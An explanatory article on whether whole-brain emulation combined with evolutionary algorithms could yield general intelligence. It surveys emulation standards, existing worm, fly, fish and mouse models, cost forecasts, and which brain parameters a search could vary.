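# Whole-brain emulation combined with evolutionary search as a route to artificial general intelligence

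## The proposal and the two methods it joins

Whole-brain emulation is the idea of copying a particular brain into software so closely that the software behaves as the brain did. An evolutionary algorithm improves something by making altered copies of it, scoring them, keeping the best, and repeating the process. The proposal is to emulate a brain and then run an evolutionary algorithm on the emulation, selecting the copies that think better, until the result reaches or passes human-level intelligence.

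Alex Mennen described the proposal in roughly that form in 2016. Mennen thought that evolutionary algorithms could probably modify uploads (the informal word for emulated minds) efficiently. If so, uploads could run such algorithms on themselves, select for something like general intelligence, and set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway series of ever more capable minds. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that random changes to a brain would do much good, and Mennen expected careless selection to change what the minds wanted. Still, the procedure is short, and on its face it doesn't require anyone to know how intelligence works.

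Mennen was writing about minds far beyond ours. The nearer target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an artificial system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they divide into ten equally weighted abilities such as working memory and on-the-spot reasoning. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several definitions, including OpenAI's, which concerns outperforming people at most economically valuable work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to any human standard, arguing that human cognition isn't general either. That objection may be fair for AI at large, but it matters less for a method that starts from a brain and looks for more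 of what brains already do.

A faithful emulation of a healthy, well-educated adult would be an AGI by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, even before the evolutionary search began. It would fall short of OpenAI's stricter definition because it would only match the person it copied. The search is needed only if the starting brain belongs to an animal or the aim is to exceed human ability. Today's strongest AI systems came from training artificial neural networks, not from this route, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats emulation as an alternative pathway with its own technical bottlenecks.

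### Copying a brain

Most later discussion of whole-brain emulation draws on Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They write that emulation requires the ability to scan a brain, interpret the scan as a model, and run the model.

Present scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections that are often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope in enough detail to show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.

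A connectome is a wiring diagram, which can't be run as a simulation on its own. Modellers also have to give every neuron a type and every synapse a strength, and add rules for how all of these change from moment to moment. They can't get many of these values from the wiring alone, so Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add a stage before the scan in which researchers record activity in the living brain. The researchers later tune the model until it reproduces the recordings.

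Running the model means applying its rules repeatedly in small time steps, while a simulated or robotic body supplies sensations and carries out movements. Hanson (1994), in *IF UPLOADS COME FIRST*, expected that an upload without this connection to the world would probably go mad. Nobody has yet run a human brain this way, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* puts the first one decades away.

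Emulating a brain is a stricter business than imitating its behaviour, and Sandberg and Bostrom give the difference a formal version. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its input and O(t) its output. One rule, f, turns the input and the present state into the next state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

Another rule, g, turns the state into output:

O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model has its own rules, F and G. It *simulates* the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It *emulates* the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that its internal steps correspond to the brain's as well as its outputs. Even an emulation would not track its original forever, because a network of just three neurons can be chaotic, with tiny initial differences growing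 into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the point with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters for evolutionary search because the search changes the system's internal structure. What doctors and biologists know about how injuries, drugs and genes affect real brains gives some guidance about altering an emulation, but little about altering the diary model, whose internal structure has nothing to do with the writer's neurons.

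A network loosely inspired by brains is even further from emulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, places such networks on a scale of how closely a design copies the brain. Very close copying gives an emulation, while borrowing a few key insights may give an AI quite unlike a person. A loosely inspired network doesn't copy any particular brain, so there is no original to check it against.

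Anyone planning an emulation has to choose how detailed a model to build and whose brain to copy, and "lower level" can describe either choice. It can mean modeling smaller parts of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom adapt a scale of eleven levels of detail from the workshop participant John Fiala, running from whole computational modules, through spiking neurons and the chemistry of cells, down to quantum interactions between molecules. "Lower level" can also mean copying a simpler animal, such as a roundworm instead of a mouse.

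The two senses are independent. A modeller could describe a worm molecule by molecule or a human brain region by region. The two kinds of model also help a search in different ways. A model of one cell may show how a changed ion channel (a pore that lets charged particles through the cell's membrane) affects that cell's firing, but a cell has no general intelligence to score. An emulated mouse behaves as a whole animal, so a tester can give it problems to solve. Below, "lower-level model" means a model of smaller parts, and "animal emulation" means an emulation of a whole animal, such as a mouse or worm.

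### Improving a thing by trial and selection

An evolutionary algorithm repeats four steps: copy the candidates, vary the copies, score them, and select the ones that go into the next round. Each altered copy is called a variant. The test that produces the scores is called the fitness function, and the description that the search alters is called the encoding.

Suppose the encoding is a list of three whole numbers and the hidden best answer is (7, 2, 5). The person running the search never sees that answer, only an error score: the total distance of a candidate's numbers from the hidden ones. The search starts from (4, 4, 4), whose error is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Four copies, each with one number moved up or down by one, give:

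| Variant | Error |
|---|---|
| (5, 4, 4) | 5 |
| (4, 5, 4) | 7 |
| (4, 3, 4) | 5 |
| (4, 4, 3) | 7 |

Half of the changes increased the error, but the person running the search discards those variants and copies the two with an error of 5. One of the next batch might be (6, 4, 4), with an error of 4. Since each round can reduce the error by at most one, the search needs at least six rounds to reach the answer, and in practice a few more. Nobody needs a theory of why 7, 2 and 5 are the right numbers.

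Real runs refine this loop. *Evolutionary Wave Function Collapse* (2026) describes a small run that evolves arrangements of tiles, with a population of ten over 100 generations, or about a thousand evaluations in total. Five times per generation, the algorithm compares three candidates and selects the best as a parent. Each parent contributes an unaltered copy and a copy mutated at up to five tile positions, and the best individual always survives. *Evolutionary Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), a survey of work on evolving networks whose units fire in pulses as neurons do, also describes crossover, in which a child combines parts of two parents.

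The three-number search works because a nearly right answer scores nearly as well as the right one. A lock with three dials, each numbered 0 to 9, would be much harder to search if the only score were "open" or "shut". A setting one click away from the answer would score no better than any other wrong setting, so selection couldn't favor it, and the searcher might have to try all thousand settings. The relation between changes and scores is called the fitness landscape. It is smooth when small changes tend to make small differences to the score, as with the three numbers. The lock's landscape is about as bad as possible. How well evolutionary search would work on an emulated brain depends a good deal on which of the two the brain resembles.

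Blind search of this kind has one famous success, the evolution of the human mind. In *AI-GAs*, a paper on algorithms that would themselves generate general AI, Clune (2019) points out that Darwinian evolution, a "remarkably unintelligent algorithm", produced the human mind starting from the simplest replicators. Clune calls this an existence proof. It shows that blind search can produce general intelligence, but not how often it would succeed or how little computation it could use. Clune concedes that natural evolution took unfathomable amounts of computation.

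### Why join them

Each method has a gap that the other seems to fill. Emulation promises a working mind without a theory of intelligence. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes it as copying biological intelligence without necessarily understanding it. Hanson compares it to porting software, since a programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding how it works, provided they have a good understanding of the language it is written in. In a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of neurons and synapses.

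In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives two separate arguments that human-level AI will come. One is that the brain is a machine and that people will learn to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Chalmers then asks which methods are *extendible*, meaning easy to improve so that they yield more intelligent systems. Artificial evolution probably is, since engineers can refine the algorithm and run it for longer, but it is not obvious that emulation is. Past a certain point, a better emulation of a brain is only a more accurate copy of the same brain, so going further requires some other method. Chalmers mentions modifying emulated brains as one possibility but doesn't say how anyone would choose the modifications.

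Franco Cortese meets the same obstacle in the Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?*. He thinks that "blind replication", his term for copying a system by reproducing its small parts without understanding how the whole works, rules out significant modifications. Someone who can't predict how one change will affect the rest of the system has no reliable way to work out which changes would achieve a goal such as better memory. Cortese proposes trial and error instead. An upload could copy itself, change the copy and look at the result. Because the copy is software, the upload could also undo the change, which a surgeon often can't. With many copies at once and a rule for choosing among them, this procedure becomes an evolutionary search.

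Emulation also helps evolutionary search by giving it a more advanced starting point. Evolution had to build nervous systems from nothing, whereas a search that begins with an emulated mouse already has eyes, memory, learning and a working brain to connect them. This would save an enormous amount of work if most of the difficulty lay in getting as far as the mouse, but much less if most of it lay between the mouse and the human.

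### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the case for the combined method needs all of the following.

1. People can obtain a working emulation of some brain.
2. Some of the changes that a search could make to that emulation would improve its general intelligence.
3. A test can pick out the improved variants.
4. Somebody can afford the computing and the time that the search would take.
5. Successive improvements lead all the way from the chosen starting brain to human-level intelligence, or past it.
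6. Running the search is morally permissible.
7. The resulting mind is one that people would want to have made.

If the first five hold, the method works. The last two concern whether anyone should use it, so someone could reject either and still accept that it would work.

Premises 2 and 5 are separate claims, because an emulated brain could be improved in a handful of features and then no further. Chalmers considers a version of this worry about people, that the human brain might be at a local maximum, a hilltop in the landscape with no easy path to anything more intelligent. He finds the idea not very plausible but leaves it open. The three-number example doesn't help settle the question, because its landscape has only one hill.

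The amount of computation needed depends heavily on how rare improvements are and how long each test takes. If, for illustration, one variant in ten thousand is better than its parent and a fair test takes a day of the emulation's running time, each improvement takes about ten thousand days of running time, or 27 years. Testing variants in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. A shorter test would reduce it, but a short test of general intelligence is also easier to pass with a narrow trick.

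The choice of starting brain affects which premises are hardest to accept. A human emulation has human-level intelligence from the start, so premise 5 is trivially true unless the aim is to go further. But the failed variants are then damaged copies of a person, which makes premise 6 very hard to accept. Starting from a mouse may ease that problem. It also makes the first premise easier to satisfy, because a mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and a human brain has more than a thousand times as many. However, the search then has to produce the entire increase from mouse-level to human-level intelligence.

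## What counts as a working emulation, and which animals have one

The term "working emulation" might describe both a program that reproduces a few minutes of recorded brain activity and a virtual mouse that could learn its way around a house. Four tests help distinguish such achievements.

The *activity test* is whether a model reproduces activity recorded from the living brain, preferably in recordings not used to tune it. The *perturbation test* is whether the model correctly predicts what happens when an experimenter switches particular cells on or off. The *body test* is whether the model makes a simulated or robotic body behave as the animal would. The *learning test* is whether experience changes the model's later behaviour the way it changes the animal's.

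A model can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. Many different settings of the neurons and synapses can produce much the same activity, so a match with recordings doesn't show that the settings are right. Perturbations are a stronger test, because a model with the wrong internal causes will tend to respond incorrectly when those causes are disturbed. To pass the learning test, a model has to change in the right way as well as start in the right state. A larval zebrafish, for example, darts away from a sudden vibration but responds less and less if the vibration repeats, and the long-lasting form of this habituation requires the fish to make new proteins. A model fish would have to dart away at first, habituate at roughly the same rate as the real fish, and still respond less some time later.

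An evolutionary search for intelligence needs a starting brain that passes the learning test, because general intelligence is in large part the ability to get better at unfamiliar problems. Suppose one variant would learn a maze in ten attempts and its parent in twenty. If the synapses are fixed in both, neither forms a lasting memory of the maze, so selection can't favour the faster learner. A network with fixed synapses can still hold information for a while in its ongoing activity, so the search could select for quick reactions or perhaps short-term memory, but not for the ability to retain what a brain is taught.

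Max Schons, who led the work on the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, says any viable emulation must include a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, changes in wiring due to activity, some of the brain's non-neuronal cells, and modulatory systems such as hormones. Writing for Asimov Press in 2026, Schons adds that no existing model has all of these.

### The roundworm

The table gives the size of each nervous system and how much of its wiring researchers have mapped. The figures are from Zanichelli and colleagues, except for the higher zebrafish count and the draft connectome, which are from Janelia, a research campus in Virginia. "Proofread" means people have corrected the software's tracing errors.

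| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in enough detail to show synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete, with about ten datasets |
| Fruit fly (adult) | about 140,000 in the brain | Complete for the brain, and for brain and nerve cord together in one male |
| Zebrafish (larva) | 100,000 to 140,000 | Draft of a whole brain, with proofreading well advanced |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain, partly proofread |
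| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain, with 104 cells proofread at its release |

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm since 1986, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm began building a simulated worm in 2011. The most complete model so far is probably BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It covers 136 of the worm's neurons, with 14 types of ion channel, but it doesn't learn. The modellers adjusted its connections until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings. When attached to a simulated body with 96 muscles, the model crawls towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. It therefore passes the body test for one behaviour and partly passes the activity test. Deleting synapses impaired the model's crawling, but this counts towards the perturbation test only if the same deletions impair crawling in living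 worms in the same way.

Ordinary computers can easily simulate 300 neurons, but the worm still has no working emulation because researchers lack the data. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons for minutes at a time, partly because the neurons move as the worm bends. Simeon and colleagues trained a purely statistical model on pooled recordings from 284 worms, and it could predict activity for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated, from how the model's errors fell as the data grew, that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

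The wiring diagram also does not fully predict how signals travel. Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from those expected from the wiring, because worm neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses.

### The fruit fly

The fly has the best-tested whole-brain model. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons using the fly connectome and software predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases. They treated all neurons as the same simple device. Each has a voltage v, which leaks back towards a resting level, and an input g, which fades:

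dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

The resting voltage V_rest is −52 millivolts, and the time constants T and τ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. A neuron fires and resets when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. When it fires, the input g of every neuron it connects to jumps by an amount proportional to the number of synapses between them, upwards if the sender is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. With the team's constant of 0.275 millivolts per synapse, a resting neuron fires if it receives input through roughly 160 excitatory synapses at once.

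The team tuned only that constant. They set it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would produce about 80% of the maximum firing in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube). Everything else came from the connectome, the transmitter predictions and earlier physiology.

The largest check covered 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. The team switched on each type in the model and noted whether MN9 fired, then bred flies in which light would switch on the same type and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but guessing "no response" every time would have scored 87%, because most types don't move the proboscis. The more impressive result is that the model found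 10 of the 14 types that do, with one false alarm.

Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% held, or 84% without this screen. The wiring clearly mattered. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 when the team shuffled the strengths at random.

Some of the successful predictions were new. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong, and they had the same effect in living flies.

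Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so an inhibitory neuron often has nothing to inhibit. This probably explains why the model missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which seems to promote feeding by inhibiting another inhibitor. The model also missed the effect of a type called Usnea, which appears to depend on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act over longer distances and times than ordinary transmitters. The model leaves out neuropeptides, the shapes of neurons, gap junctions (electrical links between cells), and internal states such as hunger. Its synapses never change, so it can't learn.

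The model does well on the perturbation test for two systems, feeding and antennal grooming. Another team has since used it to identify neurons that make a walking fly stop. But even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, and the experiments have not tested most of the brain or most of what flies do.

### The fly in a virtual body

In early 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a simulated body. The Decoder reported the company's claim under the headline *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. In its announcement, which Human Progress reposted, the company said the underlying brain model was 95% accurate. That figure matches the score on the 106 cell types, which is inflated by easy negatives, and is higher than the 91% that Shiu and colleagues give for all their predictions.

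The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean itself when dust collects on it, and then eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts events in the virtual world into activity in the matching sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and reads the output of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons. The software translates their activity into simple instructions such as turn or move forward, and a separate controller, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. The visual system runs but has little influence on the fly's behaviour, and learning is largely missing.

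So the brain model helps determine when the fly turns, grooms or eats, while the walking comes from the trained controller. A lifelike walk is weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting the wiring of a roundworm to the body of a fly. They fed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, and trained a second network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The result walked much like a real fly, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked equally well in place of the worm's, because all the learning happened in the second network.

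Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, suggests in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network attached to the virtual fly in this way might also make it walk. In the same article, Shiu concedes that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The comparison with the sphinx is a little unfair to Eon. The sphinx's second network could learn to use whatever the worm's neurons produced, whereas Eon's engineers picked descending neurons that biologists had already linked to steering, grooming and feeding. A direct check would be to shuffle the brain's wiring, change nothing else, and see whether the fly still grooms when dusty and finds its food. Shiu and colleagues ran this control for feeding, but without a body, and Eon's account of the embodied fly includes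 no such control. Until someone runs one, the fly has at best partially passed the body test, for a handful of behaviours.

Eon had to improvise the link between brain and body, and better anatomical data should help with this. In June 2026, *Nature* published a map of how the fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

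### Zebrafish, mouse and human

A larval zebrafish has about as many neurons as a fly, but it is a vertebrate, and its transparent body lets researchers watch most of its brain at once. Counts vary with the age of the fish and the region covered. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) describes a seven-day-old fish with more than 180,000 cell bodies in its brain and the front of its spinal cord.

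The most valuable datasets combine activity and wiring from the same animal. *RECURRENT NETWORKS ACROSS INTER- AND INTRA- REGIONS*, a conference abstract from Harvard, describes one such dataset. Researchers recorded a single fish's neurons and muscle output while showing it moving patterns, then reconstructed its whole brain. Proofreading alone is taking about 35 person-years for Janelia's draft connectome of a six-day-old fish.

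So far, different models of the fish have passed different tests. Vishwanathan and colleagues used the wiring of about 3,000 neurons from one fish to predict how strongly different groups of cells respond to eye position, and the predictions agreed with recordings from 20 other fish. Liu and colleagues built a simulated fish, and then a robot, that holds its place in moving water by sight. They based its circuit on recordings instead of a connectome, and used one unit to represent a whole population of neurons. Immer and colleagues trained a network on recordings covering about 70,000 neurons in one fish. The network predicts the next moments of activity fairly well but later ones poorly, and it has no body. The combined datasets make it possible to attempt all of this in one model, although Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial dataset on how the fish's synapses change with experience.

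Mouse models cover only parts of the brain. The largest mapped volume, from the visual cortex, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute modelled a column of the visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They estimated the connections from many separate experiments and tuned them to match recorded firing rates. Independent experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about wiring. Other researchers later found that its pattern of electrical currents was wrong, and improved it by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other parts of the brain.

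The most accurate predictions of mouse neural activity come from an artificial network that Wang and colleagues (2025) trained on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 visual neurons. It predicts how such neurons respond to films it wasn't trained on, which is a strong result on the activity test. But its connections aren't those of a mouse, so in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms it simulates the visual cortex without emulating it.

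Simulations of the human brain have reached the right number of neurons but little else. Lu and colleagues at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They estimated the wiring from brain scans divided into blocks three millimetres across, each of which would hold nearly two million neurons on average. Across the cortex, the simulated activity correlated with a real scan at 0.75. Since the team had tuned the model to such scans, this is a very coarse pass on the activity test, and it gives no reason to think that any particular neuron is simulated correctly.

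None of these models passes the learning test. The worm and fly models have the strongest case for passing the other tests, though each only in a narrow range of behaviour. Evolutionary search therefore has no suitable animal emulation to start from yet.

### What a scan of fixed tissue leaves out

More connectomes will help, but an emulation also needs data that they don't contain. An electron microscope shows where one neuron contacts another and how large the contact is, but very little about the receptors on the receiving side or the ion channels that control how easily a neuron fires. These largely determine the strength of a connection, and Shiu and colleagues had to use a single strength for every synapse in the fly.

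Neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond, are harder still. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 pairings between these and their receptors. A scan doesn't show which neuropeptides were active while the animal was hungry, frightened or asleep. Researchers can watch neuromodulators in living brains using fluorescent sensors, but they have sensors for only a small fraction of them.

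A brain scan records the state in which learning has left the synapses, but not the rules of plasticity by which they change. Because scanning destroys the brain, nobody can scan the same animal before and after it learns something. Researchers can compare trained animals with untrained ones, but individuals differ even without training. Between worms of the same age, as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections may vary. Modellers therefore need measurements of learning in living tissue, which may matter more for an evolutionary search than another wiring diagram.

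Some of the gaps are closing. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells, enlarging the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses. They can then stain particular proteins, so far about 20 in one specimen. Recordings made before the scan fill in more of the gaps for a fish, but in a mouse, scattered light limits recordings of individual cells to roughly the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues expect modellers to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, using relationships learned in smaller animals. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a whole brain.

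### Cost and time

Estimates of the cost and time needed to map the wiring of a mouse brain have fallen. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. In the 2026 essay for Asimov Press, Schons thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough. Most of the difference comes from proofreading. A person may need 40 hours or more to correct one mouse neuron, and Google's PATHFINDER tool cuts such work by a factor of about 80. The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to avoid much of the proofreading by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels. Neither group has yet applied its method to a whole mouse brain, so the lower figure is a forecast.

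Imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working at present speeds. Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, based on scaling up the expected cost of a mouse connectome.

An emulation costs more than a connectome because it also needs recordings, molecular data and a great deal of modelling. Schons gives these optimistic estimates:

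| Emulation | Cost | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | about $100 million | within three to eight years |
| Mouse | about $1 billion | 2030s |
| Human | tens of billions of dollars | late 2040s |

The mouse and human figures assume emulations of the small animals succeed first. Schons says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and the work could take ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human. The human cost estimate is also lower than the $100 billion for the connectome alone, so it must depend on scanning becoming much cheaper.

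Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many individuals. That would disappoint anyone hoping to preserve a particular person. It matters less for evolutionary search, which could start from a composite mouse as long as the composite behaves and learns like a mouse.

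## What would be changed in an emulated brain, and whether chance changes could improve it

An emulated brain has parameters at every scale, from the strength of one synapse to the size of the cortex. If someone builds a composite mouse that behaves and learns like a mouse, they must decide which of these parameters to alter before the search can start. This choice of encoding determines how many parameters the search must cover and how much biology the emulation must include. It probably also affects how often a random change helps.

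### Four things a search could alter

| Encoding | Numbers to vary in a mouse | What one mutation does | What the emulation must model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual synapses | roughly 260 billion | Strengthens, weakens, adds or removes one connection | The adult brain |
| Cell-type parameters | thousands to millions | Changes every cell of one type, or all connections between two types | The adult brain, including each neuron's type and what cells of that type have in common |
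| Gross features | tens to hundreds | Enlarges or shrinks a region, or changes the total number of neurons | The adult brain, plus rules for wiring in new neurons |
| Genome | roughly 3 billion DNA letters | Changes how the brain grows | Growth from embryo to adult, then a life in which to learn |

The synapse count is extrapolated from the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, assuming the rest of the brain has about the same synapse density.

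Synapses are the easiest thing to alter, because the scan already lists them. But changing one synapse in 260 billion has no effect that a test could detect, so each mutation would have to change a great many at once, and random changes on that scale would mostly do damage. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths in the fly model, the sugar-sensing neurons almost never triggered the feeding neuron. An adult's synapses also store what the animal has learned, so altering them mainly changes its memories and habits. For example, a variant may do better in a maze only because it has acquired a habit of turning left.

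Cell-type parameters are far fewer. With 100 types of neuron, a table of the probability that a neuron of one type connects to a neuron of another has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. With 1,000 types it has a million. Each type also has its own densities of ion channels and its own rules for how fast its synapses change with experience. A mutation to one of these numbers affects all the cells of a type at once, rather like a drug. The software could change an ion channel density or a learning rate in an adult brain as it runs. Changing a connection probability is more drastic, because the software has to redraw the connections, and the animal loses whatever it had learned through the old ones.

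Evolutionary search has found useful settings for numbers of this kind in one small case. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work from 2022 in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass applied an evolutionary algorithm to the connection probabilities between cell types in networks of spiking neurons. The resulting networks could carry out basic computations and control movement innately. However, they weren't emulations of any animal, and controlling movement is a long way from general intelligence.

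Cortese gives a reason to prefer changing the properties of cells. In the Lifeboat Foundation essay, he suggests that people might be able to predict how an altered neuron will behave even if they cannot predict what a whole brain region will do. If so, increasing the density of synapses, or the range of neurotransmitters a neuron can use, may be much easier than giving a brain a new faculty.

Gross features are fewer still, so they are quick to search. But a scan does not show where an additional million neurons should connect. In a growing animal, development wires the neurons together. In an emulation, the modellers would have to write their own wiring rule and hope that learning put the new cells to use.

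The last encoding is the genome, which is the one natural evolution searched. According to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), the human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs (the letters of DNA) and roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes. An emulation that used this encoding would have to simulate how genes build a brain, and every variant would have to grow up before anyone could test it. Since nobody has yet emulated an adult brain that learns, emulating one that grows from a genome is even further off.

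### How a small genome builds a large brain

A genome is much too small to contain a wiring diagram of a mammal's brain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024) estimates that the human genome holds about 10⁹ bits of information. The human cortex has about 10¹⁰ neurons, and listing all their connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits. The roundworm's genome, by contrast, could hold about 2 × 10⁸ bits, far more than the 302² (about 90,000) needed for a full table of which of its 302 neurons connect to which.

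Anthony Zador named this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in 2019. It implies that a mammal's genome contains rules for wiring a brain rather than the wiring itself. A very short rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can lay out a grid of any size.

A grid can't do much, so Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether short rules could also produce a skill. They used two artificial networks. The larger one, with about 600,000 connection strengths, had to recognise handwritten digits. The smaller one served as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the larger network, it produced the strength of the connection between them. The labels were strings of ones and zeros that represented the molecular tags that help real neurons find their partners.

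The team trained the large network on the digits for a few steps, then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting strengths. They replaced the large network's strengths with the small network's approximations and repeated the whole cycle. The quantity they wanted to make as small as possible was

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

Here G is the genome, and E₀(G) is the error the large network makes before it is trained. H(G) is the size of the genome, and γ sets how heavily that size is penalized. In practice, the team fixed the size and reduced the error.

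A network built from a genome 322 times smaller than itself (about 2,000 numbers) recognised 94% of new digits without any training. Full training gives about 98%, and guessing gives 10%. When the genome was 1,038 times smaller than the network, the untrained network scored 79%. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, an untrained network built from a genome 92 times smaller scored 76%, compared with 89% for full training.

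Two thousand numbers are much easier to search than 600,000, which is encouraging for attempts to evolve a brain through its genome. But the team used gradient descent, not evolution. Gradient descent calculates the direction in which to adjust every number, whereas mutations change them at random. The result shows that compact rules for a skill exist, but not whether random mutations would find them.

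The genome also did not make the networks better learners. On the photographs, networks built from a genome began with a higher score and then improved along the same curve as networks that began from nothing. A search for general intelligence needs networks that learn faster, and a higher initial score could easily be mistaken for faster learning. In one control experiment, however, the team shuffled the strengths that the genome had produced for the digit network. Its initial score fell to chance, but it then learned markedly faster than an ordinary untrained network. This suggests that the exact arrangement of connections held the skill, while the overall mix of strong and weak ones made learning easier. A few numbers can describe such a mix, which is a reason to alter cell-type parameters before individual synapses.

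Whether the rules carry over to new problems seems to depend on the problem. Starting from the digit genome made learning pictures of clothes slightly slower. Rules for the first two layers of the photograph network helped another network learn to read house numbers, but rules for the last two layers slowed that learning.

*The Genomic Code* (2024) argues that a compressed genome is both more robust and easier to evolve than a direct description of the body. The intuition is that a mutation to a rule produces a coordinated change. If a mutation makes a brain grow more neurons of some type, the rules by which those neurons find their partners still apply, so the new cells join the circuit. A search that altered synapses directly would have to find millions of matching changes at once to get the same result. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) gives some support.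 Artificial networks built from a compressed description performed as well as directly trained ones on two standard problems, and coped better as the problems became harder.

However, *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) notes that nobody had yet reproduced evolution's success in a way that systematically discovers powerful network designs. Searching over genomes also makes candidates harder to score. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes models in which the genome sets only the probability of each connection strength, so one genome yields many different networks. Real animals vary in the same way. A searcher would therefore have to grow several brains from each genome to judge its quality.

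### Fragile or resilient

Because nobody understands how an emulated brain works, Cortese proposed changing a copy and checking the result. He added that an upload that had made enough of these checks might learn to predict what a change would do, which would make the replication less blind.

Robin Hanson expects much less from altering brains. According to the summary of *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), his book about a future economy of emulated people ("ems"), complex brains will remain so poorly understood that nobody will be able to reorganise ems usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks. That set could still be fairly large, since in the same summary he imagines a time when 1,000 useful tweaks are available.

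He defended the view that year in a mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em*. He wrote that it would be very hard to extract a clean, general-purpose financial program from dozens of old ones that had grown tangled over decades, if you had only the machine code and not the source code. He thinks a brain is in the same condition.

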